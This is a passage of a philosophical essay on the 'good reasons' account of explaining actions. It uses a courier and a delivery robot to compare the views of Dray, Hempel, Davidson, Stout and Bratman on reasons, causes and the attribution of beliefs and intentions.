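# The "good reasons" account of rational explanation, for people and for computing systems

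## What it means to explain an action by good reasons

The good reasons account is a family of views about how to explain a rational agent's actions, with versions in the philosophy of action, the philosophy of history and sociology. They all hold that an explanation of an action should show what made it the reasonable thing to do from the agent's own standpoint. An agent, in this literature, is whoever acts, and it is disputed whether a machine can be one.

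Suppose a motorcycle courier and a battery-powered delivery robot carry parcels from the same depot to the same address. On the same afternoon, both leave the shortest route for a longer road, and their dispatcher asks why.

He could get an answer in terms of physical causes. Light from the fuel gauge reached the courier's eyes, nerve signals followed, and muscles in her arms and shoulders contracted, swinging the motorcycle left. In the robot, a voltage reading passed from the battery to the controller, which sent more current to the right-hand motor than to the left. He could also get a much shorter answer. The courier was low on fuel, and the longer road had a filling station. The robot was low on charge, and there was a charging station that way.

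The short answer is consistent with the long one and adds the purpose of the turn. It also raises questions that a description of muscles and motors does not, such as whether the tank was really too low to reach the address or whether there was a nearer station. The same answer applies to a courier in a van or a robot on legs, though their physical workings would be quite different.

Low fuel can also explain an event without being anyone's reason for it. If the engine sputters and the motorcycle slows, low fuel explains the slowing whatever the courier thinks about it. But it explains her turn only because she noticed it and took it to count in favour of turning. The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz, in *Reasons* (2007), makes the same distinction between a promise, which explains why he gives someone a copy of his book, and low air pressure in the mountains, which may affect his conduct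 without his knowing. Raz adds that a reason has to guide the action as well as start it. An agent who acts for a reason keeps track of how the action is going, usually without noticing, and corrects it when it strays. For example, a courier who meets a roadblock on the way to the station looks for another route.

The robot may reroute too, so its behaviour appears to pass that test. But it is unclear whether low charge was a reason *for the robot*. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. The robot's turn was reasonable, but an engineer may have done all the reasoning months earlier, when she wrote a rule that sends the robot to a charger once its battery falls below a fifth of its capacity.

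### Beliefs, desires and intentions

"The fuel was low" would not explain why a courier turned if she had no idea that it was low or did not care whether she arrived. Anyone who accepts this short answer is assuming that she believed the fuel was low and wanted to arrive. Philosophers call such beliefs and desires attitudes.

A belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. Its content can be stated in a that-clause, as in "the courier believes that the tank is nearly empty." Beliefs should fit the evidence, and they can be false.

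A desire is an attitude in favour of doing something or of something happening. A to-clause can usually express its content, as in "she wants to deliver the parcel by five". Desires can conflict, and a person can still want something she has decided not to pursue.

An intention is a commitment to a course of action, such as a person's intention to stop at the station. It settles what to do, at least until something prompts the person to reconsider, and it organises the smaller steps along the way. Raz points out that a driver brakes, signals and turns the wheel more or less automatically, but that these acts are still intentional because a larger intention governs them.

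### Normative, motivating and stated reasons

A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action or belief. Normative reasons can conflict. The courier's empty tank is a reason to take the longer road, the extra ten minutes are a reason not to, and what she ought to do depends on how the two compare. A motivating reason is the consideration she actually acted on. A stated reason is the one she gives when asked.

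On an ordinary day, the courier's normative and motivating reasons coincide. But suppose the filling station closed last week and she has not heard. The station no longer gives her a normative reason to take the longer road, though her motivating reason is still that she can fill up there. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way illustrate the same distinction with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, so the consideration that moves him is false and gives him no normative reason to kill her.

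Cases of error like these have led Alvarez and Way, among others, to separate what motivates an agent from what explains the action. Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivated Othello, but the fact that he believed in it explains the killing, since most philosophers agree that a falsehood cannot explain anything. Likewise, the dispatcher can truthfully say that the courier turned off because she believed the station was open, but not that she turned off because it was open. Philosophers disagree about whether a false consideration counts as a reason, and some prefer to call it an apparent reason, but the choice of term makes little difference to explaining the detour.

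Writers disagree more substantially about normative reasons. Perspectivists hold that a person's reasons depend on what she knows or reasonably believes. Their standard example, from Bernard Williams, is a man who orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks just like one. A perspectivist will say that he has a normative reason to drink it, and would say the same of the courier and her closed station. Most writers tie normative reasons to the facts and treat the man as reasonable but mistaken, which separates the question of whether he is reasonable from the question of whether he has a reason to drink.

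Normative and motivating reasons can also differ when the agent does the right thing. Alvarez and Way imagine a finance minister who introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she does so because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Similarly, a courier with an empty tank might stop at an open fuel station because her friend works there.

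The reason a person states may differ from the reason she acted on. Suppose the courier does not want to admit that she set out with an empty tank, so she tells her boss that there had been an accident on the short road. An accident would have been a good reason to turn, but it was not why she turned. People can also give the wrong reason without lying, because they can be sincerely mistaken about why they acted.

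### Which sense of "good" explains

The courier's reason might be good in fact, because the tank is low, the station is open, and the detour gets the parcel delivered. It might be good given what she believed, meaning that the detour would have been the right thing to do if her beliefs had been true. Or it might be good only as a later excuse, like the accident.

A reason explains an action by being good given what the agent believed. Once the dispatcher learns that she thought the station was open, the turn makes sense to him, even though it wasted time. A reason that is good in fact may not explain the action at all. If a bridge on the short road had collapsed a few minutes earlier and nobody knew, that would have been an excellent reason to take the longer road, but no part of why she took it. The accident story does not explain the turn either, though it may lead the dispatcher to an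 explanation of why she told it.

This is close to the test that William Dray set for historians in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). His example is Louis XIV, who withdrew military pressure from Holland in the summer of 1688 and so left William of Orange free to invade England. Louis calculated that a landing would bring civil war and long troubles there, while he dealt with the rest of Europe at leisure. The historian G. M. Trevelyan, whose account Dray quotes, calls this the greatest mistake of the king's life but still explains it. For Dray, the agent's reasons need only be good ones given the situation as he saw it. The historian adds whatever unfamiliar beliefs, purposes or principles are needed to reconstruct a calculation that supports the action. He must be able to "work" the calculation himself, rather than just copy down what the agent said.

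Dray concluded that such explanations contain an element of appraisal. Lilian O'Brien, in *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, has since argued similarly that readers of literary non-fiction must evaluate the reasons of the people they read about to gain one kind of understanding of them.

In *A "Good" Explanation of Five Puzzles about Reasons*, Stephen Finlay (2020) offers an account of why one word covers both a reason that is good in fact and one that is good only from the agent's point of view. He takes a normative reason for an action to be an explanation of why the action would be good, and he argues that "good" is always relative to some end and some body of information. The detour served the end of delivering the parcel relative to what the courier knew, but not relative to what the dispatcher knew, if he had seen the closure notice. On Finlay's view, the two of them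 can use "good" in the same sense and both be right.

Raz grants that citing the agent's belief explains an action and shows it to be intentional, but he would want the explanation to show whether the action succeeded as well. When the station is open and the courier knows it, the explanation should include the fact that it is open, because this shows that she did what she set out to do. When the station is closed, her detour is, in Raz's terms, a failed intentional action. This seems right, and it is compatible with the belief-relative sense, because her belief still explains the detour when the station is closed.

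The harder problem is telling a good reason from an excuse when the agent never deliberated. Dray allows the calculation to be one the agent would have made if he had had time. In his 1977 talk *Some Remarks about Rationality*, the philosopher Max Black defends the same allowance with an example from chess. A master playing at lightning speed can often explain afterwards why a move was right. If rationality required deliberation beforehand, a beginner who laboriously counts out his options would be more rational than the master, which is absurd. Black distinguishes this honest reconstruction from rationalization, which makes a thoughtless decision look reasoned after the fact. He admits that the two can be hard to tell apart, and that he would have preferred to leave unspoken reasons out of his analysis but saw no way to do it.

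He gives no general test, but an obvious one we could try is to ask what the agent would have done without the supposed reason. If the courier would have turned off even with a clear road, the accident was not why she turned off.

### The three claims

Put together from its different versions, the good reasons account makes three claims:

1. To explain an action is to attribute to the agent beliefs, desires and intentions in the light of which the action was reasonable.
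2. Such an explanation carries commitments about what the agent would have done had those attitudes been different.
3. Rationality is a capacity that does not depend on having a biological body.

Donald Davidson is the best-known defender of the attribution claim. His 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" identified the reason for an action with a pair of mental states. One is a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, which can be wanting or prizing them, or thinking them a duty. The other is a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson also held that the pair causes the action, but many people who accept the attribution claim reject this causal claim.

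Davidson's followers defend the counterfactual claim too. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Alvarez notes that explanations by belief and desire support such claims, and that this helped the view that explanatory reasons are mental states gain acceptance. If the courier had believed that her tank was full, she would have kept to the short road, even with the same wish to deliver on time. If she had not cared about delivering, she might have ignored the gauge. Dray concedes something weaker. According to *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, a commentary on his book, he allows that a historian who explains an event by a set of factors must also accept that the event would occur if those factors were present again. That principle applies to other couriers with empty tanks, but it does not yet establish what this courier would have done with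 a full one.

Hilary Putnam and Daniel Dennett are usually cited for the view that having beliefs does not require a biological body. Putnam argued that mental states are functional states that different materials could realise, and Dennett treats as a believer any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by assuming that it is rational. *Functional Explanations* (2014) emphasises a premise they can draw on, that beliefs and desires have, at least nominally, functional definitions, so that what makes a state a belief is what it does. Suppose the belief that power is low is defined as whatever state is produced by a low reading and, together with the aim of delivering, sends its owner to a station. This definition does not mention nerve cells. It does not follow that the robot has such a belief, since someone could accept the definition and deny that anything in the robot does enough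 to meet it.

### Where the phrase comes from

No single author need hold all three claims, and the writers who used the phrase "good reasons" were not all answering the same question. Dray was writing about the actions of historical individuals. He called his account "rational explanation" and argued against the covering law model, which holds that to explain an event is to derive it from a general law. In its place he proposed a principle about the thing to do in a given situation. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) presents this form of argument alongside the rival version of Carl Hempel, the covering law model's leading advocate.

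In sociology, the phrase "good reasons" is associated with Raymond Boudon, who followed *Toward a synthetic theory of rationality* (1993) with a reply to his critics, "More on 'good reasons'". He used the idea mainly to explain why people hold their beliefs, but he did not think reasons explain every belief. Karl-Dieter Opp quotes him on this point in *The Explanation of Everything* and lists passions, absent-mindedness and drugs among the other causes Boudon recognised. Sociologists still argue over the label, as the title of Pierre Demeulenaere's 2025 chapter, *Dissecting the "Good Reasons" and their Link to Rationality*, shows.

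Black asked what makes an action rational. He proposed that an action taken under uncertainty or risk is rational to the extent that the agent's good reasons support it. This fits with the attribution claim, but Black would have rejected the claim about bodies. In the same talk, he said that even the most sophisticated computer only executes its built-in routines, and that a fallible human being chooses its input and interprets its output.

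## Whether a good reason explains an action or only justifies it

On Dray's account, a historian explains an action by showing that it was the thing to have done, given how the agent saw the situation. A defence lawyer can show this about a client's action without knowing why the client acted. Dray's critics therefore argued that he had mistaken a kind of justification for an explanation.

The main critic was Hempel. The two forms of argument, as *Dray on Rational Explanation* gives them, are:

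| Dray | Hempel |
|---|---|
| The agent was in a situation of kind C. | The agent was in a situation of kind C. |
| | The agent was rational at the time. |
| In such a situation, the thing to do is x. | In such a situation, any rational agent will probably do x. |
| So the agent did x. | So the agent did x. |

Situation C includes the agent's own aims, beliefs and principles. For the courier, these are her wish to deliver by five, her beliefs about the tank and the station, and any rules she follows, such as never riding on the pavement. Hempel adds the premise that the agent was rational, and he replaces the judgement about what to do with a generalisation about what rational agents will probably do. These premises make the action likely but do not guarantee it, though Hempel sometimes left out the "probably".

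### Hempel's objection

The objection comes from Hempel's general view of explanation, set out in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), that a satisfactory answer to "why did it happen?" must also give grounds for believing that it happened. He illustrates this with a story of John Dewey's about washing up. Dewey took some glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew for a while, and then shrank back inside. The glasses had trapped cool air, which expanded as the hot glass warmed it and contracted as everything cooled. For Hempel, this explains the bubbles because anyone who knew these facts and the relevant laws could have expected them.

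Applied to the courier, the objection runs like this:

1. An explanation of why she turned must give grounds for believing that she turned.
2. Dray's premises are that she was in situation C and that turning was the thing to do in C.
3. These are grounds for believing that it would have been rational for her to turn. They are not grounds for believing that she did, since people do not always do the rational thing.
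4. To get from one to the other, we have to add that she was disposed, at least at the time, to do what was rational.
5. This new premise describes her and does not appraise what she did. To make use of it, we need a statement of what rational agents in C will in fact do, and that is a general law.

The result is a covering law explanation, which is what Dray set out to avoid. Hempel also argued that the appraisal adds nothing to the explanation. If the dispatcher doubts that the low tank explains the detour, he should ask whether the courier was inclined to see turning off as the thing to do, not whether it was the thing to do.

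Hempel also doubted that there is always one rational thing to do. Suppose you may draw a single metal ball, without looking, from one of two urns. One holds platinum and lead, the other gold and silver, and you do not know the proportions. You value platinum, gold, silver and lead at 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. You will draw from the gold and silver if your rule is to make the worst possible outcome as good as you can, and from the platinum and lead if your rule is to make the best possible outcome as good as you can. People who follow different rules can therefore agree about all the facts and values and still disagree about what to do, and Hempel saw little hope of showing that one such rule is uniquely rational.

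This difficulty is at least as serious for Hempel as it is for Dray, because Hempel needs to know what *any* rational agent would do. Dray could weaken his claim and say only that x was a reasonable thing to do. That would not be enough for Hempel, because if several actions are reasonable, the agent's rationality gives us no grounds for expecting one of them over the others.

### Dray's answer

Much of Dray's answer is already in his 1957 book, where he anticipated the demand for a law. Suppose a historian writes that Disraeli attacked Peel, the leader of his own party, because Peel was ruining the landed class. A defender of covering laws will say this commits the historian to the generalisation that anyone like Disraeli in certain respects, in a similar enough situation, would have attacked Peel too.

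Dray agrees that reasons are general. If Peel's policy was a good reason for Disraeli to attack him, it was a good reason for anyone sufficiently like Disraeli. But he denies that a historian who gives this reason has stated a law. A law about gases is wrong, and must be amended, if a gas fails to expand when heated at constant pressure. But if another politician just like Disraeli keeps quiet, attacking may still have been the thing to do. Dray calls the general statement a principle of action. Many exceptions would count against a principle without refuting it, and it could still explain what people did when they acted in accordance with it.

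Dray accepts that reasons help us predict actions. Someone who knew Disraeli's purposes and principles should not have been surprised by the attack. But he thinks philosophers mistake prediction for the purpose of the explanation, partly because the word "because" is ambiguous. He quotes Trevelyan, who wrote that the London smog of the early eighteenth century made it no wonder that King William, with his weak lungs, lived at Hampton Court when he could. Trevelyan might mean that anyone would have done this, or that any sensible person would have. The explanation is satisfactory either way, so a philosopher looking for a law in it can always find one.

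I think Dray is right about laws. Hempel's first step is too demanding even outside history. As *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* points out, syphilis explains paresis, a late form of paralysis and dementia, although not everyone with syphilis develops it. In history, the generalisations that Hempel needs are often unavailable. *Explaining the Explainers* gives the example of Thomas Becket, who changed his whole way of life when he became archbishop. It is hard to believe that every rational agent in his position would have done the same, but we can still understand why he did.

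Later attempts to rescue the model have had to change it. Gerhard Schurz proposed replacing strict laws with "normic" ones, which concern what normally happens, and he read Dray as having already used such laws. Schumann (2019), in *Can Normic Laws Save Hempel's Model of Historical Explanation*, replies that this misreads Dray. That must be right, since a principle about what to do differs from a claim about what people normally do. James Leach conceded much of what Dray wanted in his thesis, *Historical Explanation and Value-Neutrality*. He defended the covering law theory only on condition that its supporters build purposes into it and stop claiming that explanation is value-neutral.

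But Hempel was also right that Dray's argument is missing something. Dray says that a principle explains the actions that accord with it. The courier who stops at a filling station because her friend works there acts in accord with the principle of filling up when the tank is low, but the principle does not explain why she stopped. John Passmore made this point against Dray in 1958, arguing that a reason can be good, in the sense that we could appeal to it in our defence, and still have no influence on us.

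Hempel's extra premise does not solve this problem. Suppose that the courier is rational and that any rational agent with her aims and a tank as low as hers would stop for fuel. She does stop, but because she sees her friend. Every line of Hempel's argument is true, even though the low tank is not why she stopped.

### Davidson's "because"

The missing element is the subject of Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers were then convinced that reasons could not be causes. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Davidson named Dray among his opponents, along with Gilbert Ryle, Elizabeth Anscombe and A. I. Melden. Sandis (2015) recounts in *One Fell Swoop* that Davidson later called the movement a "neo-Wittgensteinian current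 of small red books", after a series in which several of its members published, and praised Hempel for swimming against it.

Davidson agreed with Dray that giving someone's reason always justifies the action to some extent, because it shows that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for it. But he called this sense of justification "somewhat anaemic", and it is weaker than Dray's. A man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint might one day give in to it without believing, even then, that it was worth doing. His yen explains why he drank the paint, even though he didn't think that was the thing to do.

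A reason also explains an action only under some descriptions. Davidson imagines flipping a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerting a prowler that someone is home. He did one thing, which we can describe in several ways. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, the courier's belief that the station was open explains why she took the longer road but not why she wasted ten minutes by taking it.

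Davidson's main argument starts from the fact that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks that exercise will help. All of this could be true even if he goes to the gym only to keep a friend company. Saying that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight adds something that we cannot capture by listing more of his beliefs and desires, since we can always ask whether he acted on those too.

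Melden had tried to supply the connection between reason and action by describing the action in its context. A driver approaching a turn raises his arm. He knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to do it. Melden thought that, given all this, we can see the raising of the arm as signalling and so understand it. Davidson replied that we have learned only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm. For all we know, he was waving to someone on the pavement. If by "signalling" we mean that he signalled intentionally, we have assumed the connection we were trying to explain.

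This is why Davidson held that the desire and belief must also cause the action. His proposal does not require Hempel's law about rational agents, because he thought that the law behind a causal connection need not refer to reasons. It could be a law of chemistry or neurology.

The negative part of the argument is very strong. No account on which reasons merely fit actions, including Dray's, can be complete. The positive part is weaker, because Davidson reached it by elimination. He said that causation was the best account of the "because" unless someone found a satisfactory alternative. One could also try to explain the "because" by what the man would have done without the desire, but that has its own difficulties. Most philosophers accepted both parts anyway, and the 2009 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still described the causal view of reason explanation as dominant.

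### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself later described the hardest case for the causal view. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the rope slips through. He never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally.

The climber's desire and belief would rationalise letting go, and they caused his grip to loosen. Both of Davidson's conditions therefore hold, but the climber did not let go for a reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which attitudes cause the behaviour they would justify, but in the wrong way.

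The natural response is to require that the attitudes cause the action in the right way. Davidson suggested that the right way might be through a course of practical reasoning, but then said that he despaired of spelling it out. Pamela Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, suspects that he despaired for some reason beyond the task's complexity. She quotes his later remark that one could not pick out the right sort of process without using notions like "good reason for believing". If so, we cannot explain what it is for a reason to move someone by first specifying the causal process that acting for a reason consists in, because we would already need to understand reasons to specify it.

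Causal chains can also deviate outside the agent's body. In a case from Rowland Stout's *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (1991), the dirty dishes in a man's kitchen are a health hazard, and he wants to avoid health hazards. The dishes affect another person so much that she threatens to kill him unless he washes them, so he does. The hazard is a good reason to wash the dishes, and it led to his washing them, but it is not why he did it. Unlike the climber, he acted intentionally, but he did it to stay alive.

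These cases show that an attitude can justify an action and cause it without being the reason for it, so the "because" in "because she wanted to deliver the parcel" means more than that Davidson's two conditions are met. Reasons may still be causes, since acting for a reason may always involve being moved by some special sort of cause.

### Accounts without causes

Some philosophers concluded that reasons do not explain actions by causing them. Melden held that a desire explains conduct in an altogether different sense from the way a spark explains an explosion of petrol vapour. We can describe a spark without mentioning explosions, but we cannot understand what a desire is without referring to the actions it is a desire for.

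Georg Henrik von Wright developed this line of thought in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971). He explained actions by a practical inference in which the agent intends to bring something about, thinks he cannot do so unless he does x, and so sets himself to do x. Von Wright thought that the premises and conclusion are logically connected, so the intention cannot cause the action in the way a spark causes an explosion. On this account, explaining an action means placing it in the context of the agent's purposes. The climber's fingers opened without his setting himself to let go, so there was no action to explain and his case is not a counterexample.

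Davidson answered arguments from logical connection by pointing out that we often describe an event in terms of its cause. If we say that someone has been burned, it follows that heat or something like it caused the injury, but the heat is still the cause. Similarly, a desire might cause an action even if we can't describe the desire without mentioning that action.

This answer is convincing as far as it goes, but von Wright's account also has trouble when someone has two reasons for the same action. The courier intends to get fuel and to see her friend, and she thinks that she must stop at the station to do either one. Two practical inferences therefore lead to the same stop. If she stopped for only one of these reasons, von Wright needs to say what made it that one. Margolis (1991) nevertheless prefers von Wright's strategy, and argues in *Farewell to Davidson's theory of action* that Davidson's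 is untenable on its own terms.

Hieronymi tries to meet Davidson's demand without a causal claim. Her example is Erin, who leaves a room because the meeting is over. Answering the question "why leave?" from Erin's point of view is not enough to explain her leaving, because the question may have many good answers that never occurred to her. Hieronymi thinks Davidson's original answer also fails. On his account, the considerations in favour of leaving are part of a belief and a desire that cause Erin to leave. But these could cause her to leave without her treating the considerations as reasons. The climber, for example, let go because the thought of safety frightened him, without treating it as a reason to let go.

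On Hieronymi's own account, an agent who acts for reasons takes certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act. In settling it, the agent forms an intention, and then carries it out. We explain Erin's departure by the whole fact that she took the end of the meeting to settle whether to leave, thereby formed an intention to leave, and carried it out. This works even if the meeting was not over, because she still took it to be over. Hieronymi leaves open whether the explanation is causal. She also thinks its steps are too closely connected to allow deviant chains. The climber never settled whether to let go, so this kind of explanation does not apply to the loosening of his grip.

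But suppose he does settle the question. He decides to let go on the count of three, and the decision so horrifies him that his hands open at two. He took his safety to settle the question, intended to let go, and let go, but not intentionally. Hieronymi can say that he did not *execute* his intention, which seems correct. However, she does not explain what executing an intention is, so the problem that Davidson despaired of solving remains. She grants that her account may be only an analysis of acting for reasons, which will explain actions once someone has explained its parts. It is still a good analysis, because it includes in the explanation the agent's treating something as a reason, which Dray and Davidson both left out.

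### Boris's jacket

Stout thinks the debate went wrong earlier, when philosophers decided what sort of thing a reason is. In one example, Boris buys a jacket and then returns it because he could not afford it. This explanation cites a fact about Boris's finances, which could be true whatever he thinks about them. Stout calls it an externalist explanation.

Many philosophers will want to correct the answer that Boris returned the jacket because he could not afford it. They will say the real explanation is that he *thought* he could not afford it, and that, given this belief, whether he actually could is irrelevant. Stout calls this correction the internalist shift. People who make it can still accept the original answer, but as a compound of two explanations, in which his finances explain his belief and his belief explains his action. Davidson makes the shift explicitly, by requiring a desire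 and belief behind every action done for a reason. Stout accepts that beliefs and desires can be reasons and causes, but he denies that explanations in terms of facts depend on more basic explanations in terms of beliefs and desires.

One of his arguments is that if an explanation by reasons is supposed to justify an action by showing what made it right, the fact that Boris could not afford the jacket does this, while his belief that he could not is at best an excuse. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, makes the same point with a football referee. Leaving injury time aside, the rule is to blow the final whistle when ninety minutes have been played, not when the referee *believes* they have. Otherwise, a referee who misread his watch and stopped the match after eighty-five minutes would have followed the rule perfectly.

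The best argument for the shift comes from false beliefs. Suppose Boris misread his bank statement and could afford the jacket after all. Only his belief that he couldn't afford it can explain why he returned it. But that belief would explain the return just as well if it were true. So, the argument goes, the belief must be the basic explanation in both cases, and the fact, when there is one, isn't needed.

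Stout rejects the last step because it assumes that explanations are nested, with one closest to the action. If facts and beliefs explain actions in different ways, the same action could have a complete explanation of each kind. This defeats the argument from false beliefs, but it leaves the action with two explanations. To show that the explanation in terms of facts is more basic, Stout needs a positive account of how facts explain actions.

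On Stout's account, an action results from a causal process that adapts its results to whatever is in fact rational. The courier's actions on her ride, for example, vary with what the delivery requires. The low tank explains the turn because it is one of the facts this process responds to, and it need not itself produce the turn. Stout compares this to the distance between two bodies, which helps explain the force between them although gravity, not the distance, pulls them together.

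Stout thinks the idea of a process can also deal with deviant chains. He does not discuss the climber in detail, but he might say that the climber's trembling was not sensitive to what was rational. If tying the rope to a rock would have been safer, his nerves would still have opened his hands. The man with the dirty dishes is part of a process that does adapt to what is rational, but it adapts to the threat. If the dishes had turned out to be clean and the threat had remained, he would still have washed them.

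A process can tend towards a result without having a purpose. If the water stands higher in one arm of a U-shaped tube than in the other, it falls, and one could say that it falls because this tends to make the levels equal. Stout denies that the water has a purpose, because nothing about equal levels justifies its falling. He describes an agent as "essentially a teleological machine", but to count as an agent, a machine would have to respond to what is worth doing and not just settle into some state.

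Stout also objects to the more moderate view that reasons are facts but can move us only once we have taken them in as beliefs and desires. On this view, the agent first rationally forms some attitudes, which then cause her to move. Stout's complaint is that this puts reasoning and acting in separate stages. The two stages fit the climber, but a courier who corrects her steering all the way round a bend is still responding to reasons while she moves.

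The closed station is still the hard case for Stout, because he cannot say that the courier responded to the fact that it was open. Jonathan Dancy would say that she turned because it was open, *as she believed*, and would accept that a falsehood can explain an action. Stout finds this extraordinary. He answers that she responded to real facts, such as the low tank and the distance left to go, through a process that worked on the assumption that the station was open. Saying that she believed it was open describes how the process worked, not a further fact that the process took into account.

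A follower of Davidson could reply that Stout has reintroduced the belief as a cause and merely declined to call it a reason. This reply has some force, since much of the explanation depends on the assumption about the station. But the two accounts still differ in their order of explanation. Davidson explains a purposeful action by the beliefs and desires that produced it, whereas Stout holds that we can say what someone believes and intends only because we can already see her behaviour, actual and potential, as directed at what is worth doing.

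## How beliefs, desires and intentions are attributed

Davidson and Stout disagree about what explains the courier's turn, but on either view the dispatcher has to infer her beliefs and goals from what she does. Hempel saw that this is difficult because neither a belief nor a goal implies anything about behaviour without the other. If Henry wants a drink of water, he will drink from the glass you offer him, but only if he believes that it contains drinkable water. If he believes that the streets are slushy, he will put on his galoshes, but only if he wants to go out, wants dry feet, thinks galoshes will keep them dry, and is not in too much of a hurry. Hempel concluded that behaviour can only test beliefs and goals in pairs.

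Suppose the dispatcher is watching the courier on a tracker and considers three pairs:

- **A:** she wants to arrive quickly and believes the short road is closed.
- **B:** she wants to go to the filling station and believes both roads are open.
- **C:** she wants to arrive quickly and believes both roads are open.

C is the ordinary case, so he gives it a probability of 0.6, and he gives A and B 0.2 each. He then sees her take the longer road. He thinks the chance of this was 0.9 on A and on B, but 0.1 on C, because she would have had to do something like miss her turning. By Bayes's rule, he multiplies each probability by the chance of what he saw, which gives 0.18 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.06 for C. He divides each by their total, 0.42, so that they add up to one. Next, he sees her stop at the station. The chance of that was 0.9 on B and 0.1 on A and on C, and he repeats the calculation.

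| | At the start | After the detour | After the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: speed, short road closed | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| B: station, both roads open | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| C: speed, both roads open | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The detour was evidence against C, but it did not favor either A or B over the other, because an unusual belief with an ordinary goal explained it exactly as well as an ordinary belief with an unusual goal. The stop favored B over A, because it was nine times as likely under B as under A.

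Her stop for fuel also changed the dispatcher's view of what she believed about the road, although fuel has nothing to do with roadworks. His probability that she thought the short road was closed rose from 0.20 to 0.43 when she turned off, then fell to 0.10 when she stopped. The goal of getting fuel explained the detour, so he no longer needed to assume that she thought the road was closed.

The dispatcher has reason to prefer B only over A and C. Perhaps she wanted to arrive quickly, believed the short road was closed, and believed she would run out of fuel on the long one. That combination makes both the detour and the stop likely, so he could reject it only if he already thought it improbable or if something else she did counted against it.

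Hempel thought we could still attribute beliefs and desires, because we often already know one or the other. If we have good reason to think a man is honest, we can learn what he believes from his answers. If we know what he believes, we can learn what he wants by watching him at a critical moment.

He also describes an experiment in which Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel measured people's beliefs and desires together. Their subjects chose between bets for small sums, which depended, for example, on the roll of an oddly marked die. The experimenters assumed that people maximise expected utility. On this assumption, people multiply the value of each outcome by how likely they think it is, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

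The trick that makes this possible goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose that someone prefers winning to losing, but does not mind whether she wins when the die shows a marked face or when it doesn't. If *p* is the probability she gives to a marked face, her indifference means that

*p* × u(win) + (1 − *p*) × u(lose) = *p* × u(lose) + (1 − *p*) × u(win)

Because she values winning more than losing, this can only be true if *p* is one half. The experimenter has learned one of her beliefs without knowing how much she values the money. He can use bets on this even chance to compare how much she values different sums, and then use those values to measure her other beliefs.

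The subjects' choices fitted the theory quite well, though the probabilities they acted on often differed from the true ones. But the method depends on the assumption about expected utility. If the subject chooses between bets in some other way, we cannot infer *p* from her indifference.

### Intentions

The dispatcher may also want to know what the courier intends. In 1963 Davidson thought that an intention added nothing to the desire and belief behind an action, and that the phrase "the intention with which she did it" did not refer to a further state of mind. He later changed his view. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, recalls that he had expected intending to be easy to understand once he had explained acting with an intention, but that intending came to seem more basic. One problem for his earlier view is that someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never do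 it, so there is no action for the desire and belief to have caused.

Davidson later proposed that intending to do something is judging outright that it is the thing to do. Michael Bratman, whose *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is the standard work on the subject, objected that people often settle on one of two equally good options. In his example, he can stop at either of two bookshops on his way home, sees no reason to prefer either, and decides on one. He now intends to go there, though he does not think it is better than the other.

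Bratman argues that a desire is only one influence on what a person does, whereas an intention settles what they will do unless they reconsider. Before setting off, someone who intends to go to the shop has to work out how to get there, such as which bus to catch, and rule out plans that would prevent the trip. Intentions therefore have to be consistent in a way that desires do not. A courier can reasonably want to spend an hour with her friend at the station and also want to be back at the depot by six, even if she cannot do both. She is irrational if she *intends* to do both while knowing that she can't.

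Bratman also uses this account to distinguish what people intend from what they merely expect. Two pilots each plan to bomb a munitions factory next to a school, and both know that the bombs will kill the children. One wants to destroy the factory, and the other wants to kill the children to break the enemy's morale. If a planned troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, the pilot who intends to kill the children has a reason to oppose it that the other lacks, because the evacuation would defeat his plan. Both pilots want to win the war and have the same beliefs about what the bombs will do, but their further planning shows what each intends.

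Some philosophers have tried to reduce intention to desire and belief by saying that to intend to do something is to want to do it enough and to believe that one will. Bratman replies that he might intend to stop at the bookshop while cycling home and yet not believe that he will, because he knows how absent-minded he is on his bicycle. A defender of the reduction could require only a weaker belief, such as the belief that stopping is possible. But someone with a strong desire and this weaker belief could still make incompatible plans, so the defender would have to add something to prevent that. The addition would serve the same function as an intention, so it is doubtful that intention would have been reduced to anything simpler.

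In the dispatcher's case, the difference may show before the courier sets off. If she merely wants to visit the station, she may accept an urgent second parcel that leaves no time for it, but if she intends to visit it, she will turn the parcel down or change her mind about the station.

### Radical interpretation

Asking her would help the dispatcher only if he knew what her words mean. Davidson asked how anyone could find out what another person means and believes without knowing either in advance, a task he called radical interpretation. He took the problem from W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of a language no outsider has studied exclaim "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past.

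According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson's interpreter proceeds roughly like this:

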